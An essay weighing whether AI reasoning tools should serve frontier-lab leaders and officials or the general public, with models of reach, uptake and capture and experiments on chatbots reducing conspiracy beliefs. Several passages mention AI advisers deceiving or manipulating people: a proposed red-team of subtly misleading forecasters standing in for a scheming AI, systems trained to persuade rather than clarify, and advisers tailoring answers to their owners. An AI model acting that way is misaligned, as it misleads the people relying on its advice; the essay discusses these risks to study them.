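# Should AI reasoning tools be aimed at key decision-makers or at the general public?

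## The tools, the two audiences and how better judgement could lower risk

An AI reasoning tool is an AI system that a person uses to form better beliefs or make better decisions. Some forecast events, some check facts, some gather and summarise research, and others coach a user through a choice. People who work on these tools often call the field "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people work out what is true. The terminology is still unsettled. The forum post *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* prefers the phrase "AI intellectuals" and lists "wise AI advisors", Chris Leong's term, among the names for related ideas.

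Some people build or fund these tools to lower catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of an outcome such as mass death, or the permanent loss of human control to AI systems or to a small group using them. They broadly agree that better reasoning would help but have not settled whose reasoning to improve. One strategy is to give the tools to the few people who run frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable AI models), regulate them, or research the safety of what they build, and the other is to give the tools to everyone.

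### What the tools would do

Much of the recent thinking comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The series that opens with its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines nineteen technologies, in five clusters, that developers could build with near-term AI. Early versions of a few already exist.

| Cluster | Tools |
|---|---|
| Collective epistemics: what a society believes and whom it trusts | Community notes for everything (short correcting notes beside misleading content); rhetoric highlighting (flags on persuasive but misleading sentences); reliability tracking (a speaker's record of true and false statements); epistemic virtue evals (tests of AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation); provenance tracing (where a claim came from and how solid its sources are) |
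| Angels-on-the-shoulder: help with one person's decisions | Aligned recommender systems (feeds that users still approve of later); personalised learning; deep briefing (the facts and trade-offs behind a decision); reflection scaffolding (a coach that asks probing questions); guardian angels (warnings before an action the user may regret) |
| Strategic awareness | Ambient superforecasting (probabilities on request, at the level of the best human forecasters); scenario planning on tap; automated OSINT, or open-source intelligence (analysis of publicly available information) |
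| Coordination | Fast facilitation of group decisions; automated negotiation; a "magic network" that introduces people who ought to know each other |
| Assurance and privacy | Cheap, neutral arbitration; confidential monitoring of agreements; structured transparency (ways to hold institutions to account without exposing secrets) |

The last two clusters are borderline cases under the definition, since they mostly help groups reach and keep agreements. The others directly concern what a person believes or decides.

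Suppose an executive at a frontier laboratory must decide this week whether to release a new model. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), in the instalment on personal decision aids, proposes a deep-briefing tool that would work like an expert chief of staff. After a short conversation about the decision and the executive's priorities, it would read emails and other private material for context. It would then look for precedents, map who cares about the outcome and how much power they have, and generate options, such as releasing now, releasing to a few customers or delaying for more tests. It would look for the weak point in each option and mark what nobody yet knows. The executive would get a short brief with a confidence level on each point and could open any part for detail. They could also change an assumption (say, that a safety test understated what the model can do) and run the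 analysis again.

The laboratory is an illustration; Forethought suggests organisations in fields such as finance, law and healthcare as early users. It also names two difficulties. First, much of what matters in a decision is hard to put into words, so the tool may never receive it. Second, in January 2026 Forethought judged that language models did well on standard situations and worse as a case turned on its particular details, and the release of a model with new capabilities is far from a standard situation.

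A tool for voters could instead add corrections to the articles they read. *Design Sketches* (Forethought, 2025), in its instalment on collective epistemics, shows a mock-up of an article that blames AI data centres for a town's water crisis. A small card beside the claim explains that agriculture contaminated the water. The town is fictional, but the method builds on Community Notes on X, where users write corrections and the site displays one if many readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. In Forethought's version, an AI system writes the note and a second system predicts whether readers of differing views would approve of it, so the card can appear before readers vote. The prediction is then checked against readers' actual ratings.

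Forethought put the cost of such a note at very roughly one to ten US cents for a tweet-length post, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. Checking every sentence that one person reads would cost far more. At five model calls a sentence, an hour's reading would use about three million tokens (the small chunks of text by which developers price the use of a model) and cost at least a dollar, possibly hundreds. Prices may fall, but many readers can share the cost of a public check, while a private analysis serves one user. The executive also has to ask for the brief and hand over confidential material to get it, whereas the voter only has to notice the card and believe it.

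### Who would use them

Three groups count here as key decision-makers. Laboratory leaders choose which models to train, when to release them and how much computing power to devote to safety. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that this last choice will matter more as AI systems take over research, because the allocation of computing power will increasingly determine which technologies advance first. Regulators and senior officials choose what companies must test and disclose, what to prohibit, and whether to seek agreements with other states. AI safety researchers choose which dangers to look for and what would count as evidence that a model is safe. They seldom have the final say over a release or a law, but leaders and officials rely on their findings, so their mistakes can affect those decisions without anyone noticing.

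The general public is everyone else, as voters, consumers and employees. Journalists, advisers, analysts and civil-society groups act as intermediaries between the public and the decision-makers. A legislative aide condenses a technical report into a page for a senator, and a reporter turns the same report into a story for voters. Forethought compares this to weather satellites, whose data almost nobody looks at directly but which give many people better forecasts. A tool for intermediaries could therefore improve what both audiences believe, even if neither uses it.

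### Three routes from better judgement to lower risk

The most direct way a tool could lower risk is by correcting a mistaken belief that would otherwise lead one person, such as a laboratory leader or a minister, to do something dangerous. Lukas Finnveden makes the case for this in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks most AI takeover risk comes from "unforced errors". In his view, the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI systems to seize control, but many of them underestimate the danger. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger.

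That figure is Finnveden's subjective estimate, and it depends on the leader acting differently if better informed. Some leaders would, but a briefing won't change the decision of a leader who already takes the risk seriously and releases the model anyway because a rival will otherwise get there first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a separate problem of incentives and propose separate tools for it, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification systems.

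A better-informed public can lower risk by demanding a policy or by tolerating one. For demand to work, voters must come to understand a danger, politicians must see votes in a rule against it, the rule must pass and companies must comply. A reasoning tool acts directly on only the first of these four steps. Tolerance requires less of the public, since an official who already wants strict testing may need voters only to accept slower or more expensive products.

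Forethought expects most of the benefit from collective tools to come from their effect on speakers. If companies and politicians know that lies and evasions will make them look bad, they will lie less, and even people who never use the tools will get better information. Forethought describes two stable conditions for a society, by analogy with corruption. In one, honesty is the norm, people investigate suspected lies, and most public information is reliable. In the other, lying is unremarkable and often benefits the liar. An honest society would more easily see which actions risk catastrophe and correct the incentives behind them. This is a simplified model, and Forethought does not claim to have measured how far any tool would move a real society from one condition to the other.

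Someone in power may also mean harm, or want to use AI to take more power than the law allows, and better judgement in that person makes matters worse. Protection then has to come from outsiders who notice the abuse and can do something about it. Finnveden suggests that, if AI advice becomes powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so that each can check the others. The public can help too. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short forum note, argues that a would-be autocrat will struggle to win a popular or legislative majority if everyone correctly understands their own interests, unless the majority really would gain. But it notes that a strong enough executive branch can act first and present the result as settled, however unpopular it is.

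### Reach, uptake, judgement shift, influence and capture

The case for either audience comes down to four quantities, which multiply together. *Reach* is how many people in an audience could use a tool. *Uptake* is the share of those people who use it on the questions that matter; an executive who has a chatbot polish emails but never consults it about a release adds nothing. *Judgement shift* is how often use corrects a mistaken belief or decision. *Influence per person* is how much one corrected person changes the probability of catastrophe. As a formula:

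reduction in risk ≈ reach × uptake × judgement shift × influence per person

The comparison depends on how many people use a tool and how much influence they have, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 key decision-makers have access to a tool, 10% use it on important questions, and it corrects a serious mistake for 5% of those users. One person ends up with better judgement. If a public tool is available to 200 million adults, only 1% use it, and the rate of correction is the same, 100,000 people end up with better judgement. On these assumptions, the strategies are equally effective if the one decision-maker has 100,000 times the influence of the average corrected voter, which is not an absurd ratio for the head of a frontier laboratory. A modest change in uptake on either side would make one strategy better than the other.

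Forethought also worries most about uptake, for both audiences. The collective tools are most valuable when they reach many people, and most people will not care enough to seek them out. Forethought warns that the people who would gain most from coaching tools may be the least willing to start using them, and that this could matter a great deal for important decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories.

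The formula oversimplifies in an important way by treating each person's influence as independent. Correcting one voter's judgement changes almost nothing, but correcting a majority's can change a government, so influence per person in the general public depends on how many others the tool has already reached. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* similarly distinguishes tools that could help if only a few important people adopt them from tools that help only when everyone does.

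*Capture* means bending a tool, or people's trust in it, to serve its builder, owner, user or a government instead of the truth. It can turn the whole product negative, because a captured tool worsens judgement and every additional user adds to the damage. The harm can outlast the original fault if it comes with *trust lock-in*, in which a tool that won trust early stays dominant even when it does not deserve that trust. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, from April 2026, similarly warns that better systems could struggle to replace early, imperfect ones.

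### Where the question came from

Early proposals covered both audiences. Finnveden's *Project ideas* (Forethought, January 2024) included an AI product to advise government officials and civil servants, tools for researchers, and products for a much broader audience of consumers who want help with difficult topics or big personal decisions. He did not rank them. He also suggested a non-partisan government agency that would use frontier AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the United States Congress information independent of the president's staff.

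Finnveden's August 2024 essay leaned towards decision-makers, as he wanted frontier companies and governments to see early how good AI advice could become, so that they would invest in it and prepare. But he tentatively guessed that builders should improve their tools outside government first, because officials would be harder to work with. He also called it "probably great" for these capabilities to become widely available quickly.

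In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 30% of the people trying to prevent existential catastrophe should be doing this work, which they took to include tools for coordination and for specific dangers as well as tools for reasoning. They argued mainly that, with AI moving so fast, speeding up a protective tool by a few months could bring it into use before the danger it guards against.

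That summer, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to work on pilot projects for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. In its announcement, the foundation warned that "leaders and other decision-makers may be disoriented" and steer the world into catastrophe, but it hoped for tools that would help everyone follow events and act together. Forethought's design sketches, published between 25 December 2025 and 5 February 2026, also covered both audiences, with tools for a single decision-maker in one instalment and tools for whole societies in another.

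By the spring of 2026, Forethought expected AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing these tools, so that anyone willing to use enough computing power would be able to build strong ones quickly (*AI for AI for Epistemics*). If that is right, the choice of whom to build for matters more than it did when useful tools were hard to build.

Forethought raised that choice in *The good, the bad and the ugly*, under the heading "Whose epistemics?" in a list of topics the piece had not covered. It called for work to distinguish scenarios where a good outcome requires raising the floor, by improving everyone's reasoning, from those where it requires raising the ceiling, by improving the reasoning of the people who already think most clearly. Forethought did not say which of the two a good outcome depends on. The floor and the ceiling do not correspond neatly to the general public and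 key decision-makers. Some of the clearest thinkers hold no power, and a minister or a chief executive may reason no better than the average voter, in which case a tool that raised the floor would help them too.

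## Arguments for reaching a few people and for reaching everyone

If a catastrophe would come from a bad decision in a laboratory or a ministry, AI reasoning tools should help the people making that decision. Helping the people who could stop an abuse of power matters more if that is the likelier cause, and there are far more of them. Most writers on these tools worry about both dangers, which may be why few of them firmly favor either audience.

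### Mistakes by powerful people

The argument for reaching a few people rests on Finnveden's claim, in a 2024 essay for Forethought, that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", meaning avoidable mistakes. AI systems could probably take control only if people with power let them, for instance by giving a poorly understood system too much authority. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of human extinction also comes from unforced errors, and strongly suspects that the great majority of people, who don't want extinction, could stop the few who might want it.

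Finnveden estimates that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve his probability of a takeover. (A person is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the things they call 10% likely actually happen.) This shows how much he thinks is at stake, not how much a tool would achieve. Someone who agreed with him and put the chance of a takeover at 20% would put it below 10% in a world of calibrated beliefs. If a tool closed a twentieth of the gap between today's beliefs and calibrated ones, and the risk fell in proportion, the chance would drop by a little over half a percentage point. That would be a remarkable achievement for a piece of software, but much less than a halving. Finnveden also refers to "people" in general when he gives the estimate, although he has just been discussing the powerful, so he leaves open how much of the drop depends on leaders and how much on everyone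 else.

Zershaaneh Qureshi extends the claim beyond AI in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a September 2025 article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Qureshi thinks harmful decisions mostly come from misunderstanding a situation, missing the consequences or failing to find a less harmful solution, and that truly malicious actors are fairly rare. The article's examples are governments ignoring climate scientists for decades, reacting badly to early warnings about COVID-19 and rushing into wars that every side later regretted.

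The examples only partly fit the argument. Climate scientists had already told governments what was happening, and much of the remaining problem was that governments were unwilling to bear the costs or had not agreed on how to share them. Qureshi grants that people sometimes know about a problem and still fail to act, and cites the political scientist James Fearon, who traces many wars to the difficulty of sharing information or making believable promises. A tool that improves one leader's beliefs would help only when the problem is ignorance.

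If ignorance is the main problem, Finnveden sees two reasons to show the tools to AI companies and governments early. When AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy, they will have the best models and algorithms, so they will be able to improve reasoning tools faster than anyone else. They will also make the decisions he most wants to be well informed. An early demonstration is meant to alert people, so it wouldn't matter much if it stopped working on later models or if a large company overtook the group that built it. He would also like teams inside the AI companies to work on these tools, partly because outside groups may fall behind if the companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

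Finnveden gives another reason to move early, which he calls a "veil of ignorance". People are more willing to support a new way of finding the truth when they expect it to agree with them. For example, a chief executive may happily pay for an AI forecaster while assuming its forecasts will favor the company's plans, but has a motive to suppress it once it forecasts trouble.

He is unsure how well demonstrations would work. Leaders may judge AI by their gut impression of how smart a model is, or by its scores on unrelated tests, and ignore a special demonstration of forecasting. He also notes that judgemental forecasting, in which people put probabilities on future events and keep score, never took off among human professionals. He guesses that forecasting skill was useful, but not enough to let newcomers outcompete experienced professionals, and that professions change their habits slowly.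 He expects AI forecasters to catch on more easily, because AI developers already measure performance numerically and because AI will eventually beat human experts by a margin that is hard to ignore.

The need for quick decisions is another argument for reaching a few people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about what would follow if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, includes a thought experiment in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. In a crisis that lasts 31 hours, voters can affect the decision only through choices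 they made beforehand, such as whom they elected.

An AI adviser would be only a partial remedy. It could speed up the analysis, but a president would still have to read it, argue about it and give orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions would still hold decisions back. Its recommendations cover both audiences. They include making it more likely that politicians and the heads of AI companies are responsible, competent and accountable, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries.

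### People who can refuse to go along

The strongest reason to reach everyone is that people act differently on a belief when they know others share it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model has passed all its safety tests, but the tests barely cover the most serious danger. Ten legislators may each work this out and still keep quiet because none wants to be the only one objecting. If every legislator, reporter and voter can call up the same analysis, each knows that the others have probably seen it too and has less reason to fear objecting alone. Forethought, in its February 2026 sketch of tools for strategic awareness, expects that widespread access to similar analyses would make it much harder to manipulate the story people tell about events.

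Wide access would also reduce the information advantages of large companies and state intelligence agencies. They know things that the rest of society doesn't, because investigating what an organisation is really doing takes skilled people a long time. Automated open-source intelligence could do that sort of analysis with little labour. It could not supply private information, though, and Forethought concedes that the facts are often best hidden where people most need the analysis. People who expect this scrutiny would also have a new reason to be careful about what they reveal. Forethought's best guess is that the tool would still do more good than harm, because so much public information goes unused, but it isn't confident.

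Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, uses the same reasoning about the danger that a small group seizes power. In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, the forum note she posted in April 2026, she draws on work by Riedl and colleagues that distinguishes four ways in which democracies decay:

| Route | Examples | Would well-informed voters block it? |
|---|---|---|
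| A strong party captures the legislature | India, Turkey, Hungary | Mostly, since it needs a legislative majority |
| A populist president overrides institutions by appealing to the voters | Venezuela | Mostly, since it needs a popular majority |
| The executive grabs power while the opposition and institutions are weak | Tunisia, Brazil | Not directly; people would have to see it coming and organise against it |
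| Elites collude, with weak parties and a weak civil society | Indonesia, Guatemala | Not directly |

Where voters can't block the route themselves, Hadshar suggests that the other branches of government might, because courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. If everyone could see that a better-funded Congress was in their interest, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding. Judges would be more likely to stand up to a presidential order if everyone recognised it as an attempt to gain power. She also cites Singh, who treats coups as coordination games, in which each person acts according to what they expect others to do, so controlling information is crucial to anyone planning one.

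This argument applies far more to abuse of power than to honest mistakes. If a laboratory misjudges its own model, it might not help at all for everyone to understand their own interests, because the public may lack the technical facts. Voters could still help by supporting a rule that requires outside experts to check the model, but then the experts' judgement matters too.

Fear of unequal access leads to the same recommendation. Forethought thinks its strategic-awareness tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. Some of the tools may work better the more computing power a user can buy, so the rich could use better foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Well-informed elites could even prefer to keep the public confused. Writing for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi similarly argues that the most powerful actors will have better technology by default, and that wide access could stop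 any single group from gaining a dangerous advantage. Qureshi adds that achieving wide access may take deliberate effort.

This recommendation fits poorly with Forethought's own forecast of who will use the tools. Strategic analysis may take a lot of the user's time and a lot of money to run the models, so Forethought expects the main users at first to be governments, companies and other organisations. Someone inside each organisation would have to stake their reputation and some of its resources on the new tool. The public would benefit indirectly, for example through forecasts inside a search engine or news articles that draw on automated intelligence. In the near term, wide distribution would therefore mean that many competing organisations have access, which protects the public only if some of them want to share what they learn.

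### How many people have to use each tool

Hadshar's note also helps with the narrower question of how many users each tool needs before it is worth having. The table collects her examples.

| Tool | Benefits from a small number of users | Benefits that need wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracing, rhetoric highlighting, reliability tracking | Academics, lawyers and economists could use their political and advisory influence much more effectively | Much of the benefit to society, which depends on widespread trust in the tools |
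| Coordination tools | She gives no example | Some benefits need most of civil society to coordinate through AI tools |
| Automated open-source intelligence | Journalists could use it | She gives no example |
| Superforecasting and scenario planning | Influential elites could use them, though they might also use them for harm | She gives no example |
| Reflection scaffolding and guardian angels | A handful of key decision-makers could make them "extremely consequential" | She gives no example |

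How many people a tool must reach depends on whose behaviour it is meant to change. An AI guardian angel that talks a minister out of a rash order needs only one user. A public record of how often a politician lies gives even a single careful reader better information, but it does little to deter the politician if voters never look at it.

The small groups of users in the middle column are mostly intermediaries, such as journalists, lawyers, economists and academics, who don't run laboratories or ministries. A tool that needs only a few users therefore doesn't have to be aimed at leaders. A provenance tool, for example, could be useful once it spread through a few newsrooms and law firms, long before most citizens had heard of it.

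Hadshar sees narrow use as a reason to think the work is tractable. Building a tool requires no new law, and the tools in the middle column don't need a mass audience either. She adds that many other plans for reducing AI risk depend on government or laboratory policy, so they could all fail together if the politics turned against them. Tools that don't depend on either would make the set of plans more robust. On that view, a tool for laboratory leaders has a weakness, because it fails along with the other plans if the leaders stop listening.

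She wrote the note in half an hour and set out only the optimistic case, expecting others to supply the pessimistic one. She doesn't estimate how many users count as a handful, or how many would have to use a truthfulness record before it changed a politician's behaviour. Guardian angels also have to reach the right handful of people, which is harder than it may seem, because a decision-maker who welcomes a tool that challenges their plans is probably already less likely to make an unforced error than one who refuses it.

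### Questions with no quick answer

Both strategies assume that the tools give good advice on the questions that matter. Wei Dai, who has warned about this for several years, expects AI systems to be worse at philosophy and long-range strategy than at most other things. AI training depends on huge quantities of data, fast and cheap feedback, or both. A system learning to write programs can test each one within seconds. But if a system advises a government to delay a technology to make the next decade safer, the results take years to appear, and even then nobody can see what would have happened without the delay.

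Dai thinks such systems could even hold back fields where answers are hard to check. They may become better at producing plausible arguments, or at convincing people that their own bad ideas are good, than at making real progress. Forethought has the same worry about tools for conceptual research. People can't easily tell a real clarification from one that only feels satisfying, so a developer who trains a system on what people find helpful might end up with one that is persuasive rather than clarifying. But Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting without severe problems of this sort, because the answers to questions about next month are soon known.

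The objection weakens the case for leaders more than the case for a public fact-checker. Records and measurements can settle whether agriculture or a data centre contaminated a town's water. An executive's questions, such as whether a laboratory should slow down or what would count as proof that a new model is safe, are much closer to the strategic and conceptual questions on which Dai expects AI to do badly. But the difficulty depends on the question and only loosely on the audience. A voter who asks how worried to be about AI is asking a question just as hard as the executive's. Forethought also notes, in its sketch of forecasting tools, that past frequencies help least with some of the questions that matter most.

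Finnveden proposes a way to get some feedback on long-range questions. An AI system can learn to forecast tomorrow's newspaper from enormous numbers of questions that other AI systems write and grade. There will be less data for events one to twelve months away, but researchers can instruct different systems to reason in different ways and see which ways give better forecasts. He expects no ground truth to train on for events more than a year away, so people would have to judge those forecasts themselves, using the one-to-twelve-month results to decide which kinds of argument to trust. This works only if people can understand the lessons from those results and apply them elsewhere, such as that arguments from analogy tend to do well or badly.

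A complementary idea is to train a model only on text written before some date, perhaps 3, 30 or 300 years ago, and ask it to forecast what came next. This would allow tests of long-range reasoning today. Finnveden says this is surprisingly annoying in practice because websites revise old articles, and the revisions reveal later events. He notes that Halawi and colleagues handled this by limiting their forecasting system to a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web.

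These proposals rest on the assumption that what makes for good reasoning about next spring also makes for good reasoning about the next decade. That may be least true in the case people care about here, where AI itself transforms the conditions that earlier forecasts relied on. To test how much can go wrong, Finnveden suggests having one team build forecasters that are as subtly misleading as possible, then seeing whether people who take their advice notice. He thinks that if people ended up believing terrible forecasts, we should assume a scheming AI system could also mislead us about the long term.

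Another reply is that the tool needs only to improve on what decision-makers do now. Forethought argues that a scenario-planning tool with little validation could still be useful if it made people consider possibilities they would have missed. Another forum user went further, telling Dai that the Claude model of the time already reasoned better about philosophy than the US president or the general public. Dai replied that AI systems could give very different answers to different people, and wondered what xAI's Grok tells Elon Musk, the company's founder. A leader who controls an AI adviser may therefore get worse advice than an ordinary user.

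Dai has also raised a possibility that would weaken his own objection. AI could speed up strategic thinking more than technology, because science often has to wait for experiments while strategy and philosophy seemingly don't. He said he wasn't sure what would follow from this. He has also come to think that, if nobody can pause AI development, good strategic advice may be more important than good philosophical advice, because humans are so bad at strategy. Still, he sees a problem with both audiences, since neither decision-makers nor the public would necessarily think to ask the right questions or trust the answers.

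I think the objection is a reason to expect current systems to shift judgement less on grand strategy than on factual questions. It is too early to say whether this will hold for future systems.

### Putting numbers on the choice

The formula reach × uptake × judgement shift × influence per person helps show where the two cases disagree. In the example below, the judgement shift can differ between leaders and citizens. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study.

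| | Leaders | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 100 million |
| Uptake | 5% | 2% |
| Judgement shift | 10% | 5% |
| People corrected | 1 | 100,000 |

As in the earlier example, the two strategies do equally well when a leader has 100,000 times a citizen's influence. If correcting one leader lowered the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, correcting one citizen would have to lower it by a millionth of a percentage point for the two to be equal.

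The tie depends heavily on the inputs. Doubling uptake among leaders lowers it to 50,000, and cutting their judgement shift from 10% to 1%, as Dai's objection might suggest, raises it to a million. If each of the four percentages could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the tie could fall anywhere between about 1,200 and 8 million. Experiments can narrow the range for judgement shift, and usage records can narrow it for uptake, but influence per person is much harder to measure.

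The 200 leaders also differ in influence. Suppose ten of them hold nearly all of it. At 5% uptake and a 10% shift, the chance of correcting at least one of those ten is about 5%. Across all 200, if each leader's case is independent of the others, there is a 37% chance that the tool corrects nobody. A funder who backs many projects can accept those odds, but a team with one product and one year of funding may not want to.

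To add capture to the model, let c be the probability that someone captures the tool, and let h be the harm a captured tool does, as a multiple of the benefit an honest one would bring. The expected benefit is then the original benefit multiplied by

(1 − c) − c·h

With c = 0.2 and h = 1, the multiplier is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the tool keeps 60% of its value. With c = 0.4 and h = 2, the multiplier is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the world would be better off without the tool. The multiplier is zero when c = 1/(1 + h), which is a 50% chance of capture if h is 1 and a 33% chance if h is 2.

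The two audiences may well have different multipliers. If the multiplier were 0.6 for the leaders' tool and 0.3 for the citizens' tool (for example with c = 0.35 and h = 1), the tie would fall from 100,000 to 50,000. Trust lock-in would raise h by keeping users loyal to a captured tool, and misuse by elites would raise h for a tool that only they had.

### When one bad judgement is enough

The number of people a tool corrects is a good measure of its benefit only if each correction helps on its own, and in a race it may not. Suppose five laboratories are each close to building a dangerous system, and the world is safe only if all five judge the danger correctly. If each has an independent 60% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. In other cases, one actor with good judgment might be enough, for example if any one of five institutions could expose an abuse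 and stop it. With the same probabilities, the chance that at least one judges correctly is about 99%.

| | All five must judge rightly | One of the five is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Each has probability 0.6 | 7.8% | 99.0% |
| A tool raises all five to 0.7 | 16.8% | 99.8% |
| A tool raises one to 0.9 | 11.7% | 99.7% |

In the race, modest help for every laboratory does more good than a lot of help for one. Even a perfect adviser for one laboratory would raise the chance that all five get it right to only 13.0%, because the other four could still get it wrong. An organisation that wants to help leaders in this situation should therefore care a great deal about the laboratory least interested in its product.

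The opposite is true when one sound actor is enough and each is unlikely to succeed. In that case, it is better to make one newspaper or one court very good than to improve them all slightly. Suppose each of five watchdogs has a 0.1 chance of noticing an abuse, so the chance that at least one notices is 41%. Raising all five to 0.2 increases that chance to 67%, while putting the same total improvement into one watchdog, which raises it to 0.6, increases the chance to 74%.

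The calculations assume that the five judge independently, which they wouldn't if they all relied on the same tool. In the extreme case they would all be right or all be wrong together, and both columns of the table would start at 60%. That would be much better for the race and much worse for the watchdogs. It might therefore be good for every laboratory to rely on the same tool, but bad for every newspaper, court and opposition party to do so.

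Laboratories also react to one another. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum essay, expresses the hope that trustworthy AI advisers would recognise an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can manage, and advise against it. The essay also warns that some groups might listen to cautious advisers while others raced ahead, which would turn a "stag hunt" into a "prisoner's dilemma". In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does.

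Some invented scores show how the change happens. Two laboratories each score 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a laboratory that holds back while its rival races scores 0. A laboratory that believes the warning values racing alone at 3, so it will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. A laboratory that dismisses the warning values racing alone at 5, so it races whatever its rival does. The first laboratory can see this and races too, since 1 is better than 0, even though its leader is right about the danger.

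As a remedy, the essay proposes building institutions above the individual advisers, such as structured debates and new kinds of scientific body, that could bring their conclusions together. Legislation is another possible remedy. If one legislature could bind all five laboratories and also had a 0.6 chance of judging rightly, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 7.8% to 60%, ignoring enforcement and laboratories abroad. The public has more influence over that legislature than over any of the companies.

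But public influence has thresholds too. The 100,000 citizens in the model are 0.1% of the 100 million. If a policy has 49.95% support, they can create a majority by all switching from opposition to support. If it has 45% support, their switching doesn't change the outcome, and the tool would have to correct the judgement of about five million people, for example with 25% uptake and a 20% judgement shift. Politics is less mechanical than a referendum, and a small group that cares intensely can move a legislator. Still, a public tool may achieve very little for years and then a great deal suddenly, which an average influence per citizen would hide.

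The formula also fails when the effect of reaching one audience depends on the other. Suppose a strict testing rule needs an official to want it (probability 0.2) and the public to accept it (probability 0.5). If the two are independent, the rule has a 10% chance. Raising the official's probability to 0.3 makes that 15%, and raising the public's to 0.6 makes it 12%. Doing both makes it 18%, a gain of 8 percentage points, compared with 7 for the two separate gains combined. If the public's probability were only 0.1, the same increase for the official would add one percentage point instead of five. So the best audience depends on which of the two is currently the main obstacle.

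Opinions also spread between the two audiences. A minister who changes her mind can persuade colleagues and voters, and a reporter with a good tool for tracing where claims come from can correct a story that ministers and voters both read. The reporter influences the outcome mostly through what those readers go on to do, so a model that counted the reporter and the readers separately would count the same benefit twice.

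## Experiments on how AI tools change ordinary people's judgement

Judgement shift is the easiest of the formula's four quantities to measure. Researchers can have some people discuss a mistaken belief with an AI system while others chat with it about something harmless, then ask both groups how confident they still are in the belief. Several teams have done this with ordinary adults since 2024, mostly on conspiracy theories, which many people believe and are usually hard to talk out of. These experiments can't measure uptake, because the researchers pay people to use the tool.

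### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Later experiments followed the design of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The study excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. In the first experiment, 60% of the remaining participants, chosen at random, had three rounds of written conversation with the model, which was instructed to argue them out of the theory by responding to their evidence. The other 40% discussed a neutral topic with it. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

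Confidence fell 16.8 points more among people who argued with the model about their theory than among people who discussed the neutral topic. In a second experiment with slightly different wording, the difference was 12.3 points. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued about their theory ended with confidence below 50, compared with 2.4% of the others. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months and found no detectable rebound. Even if everyone who failed to reply had returned to their original belief, the estimated drop would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in fifteen other conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell, by about three points.

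A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to a summary in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But almost three-quarters of the people who argued with it finished at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton called the study an important step forward but doubted that it had addressed the longings that draw people to such theories.

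Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, reasoning that people defend a belief harder when it concerns their own health. Confidence fell 7.9 points more among participants who debated the model than among those who talked to it about the fire service, and 12% crossed the midpoint of the scale, compared with under 1% of the comparison group. The effect was smaller than in the original study, but it is more informative than another success by the original team would have been, because a separate team found it.

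*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations with AI on people who believed a conspiracy theory and on people who believed none but held another belief most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and only 5 for the other beliefs. More than 40% of the people who began the conversation stage dropped out, and no group discussed a neutral topic, so the arguments may not have caused all of the fall in confidence.

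In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did include such a group when they repeated the original design with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. The drop was close to the 2024 figures.

| Experiment | People analysed | Comparison | Extra drop in belief, in points (*d*) | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2,190 across two experiments | Chat on a neutral topic | 16.8 (1.15) and 12.3 (0.79) | Two months, in the first experiment |
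| Boissin and colleagues, 2025 | 955 | Participants' own earlier ratings | 10 for conspiracy theories, 5 for other beliefs | Straight after the chat |
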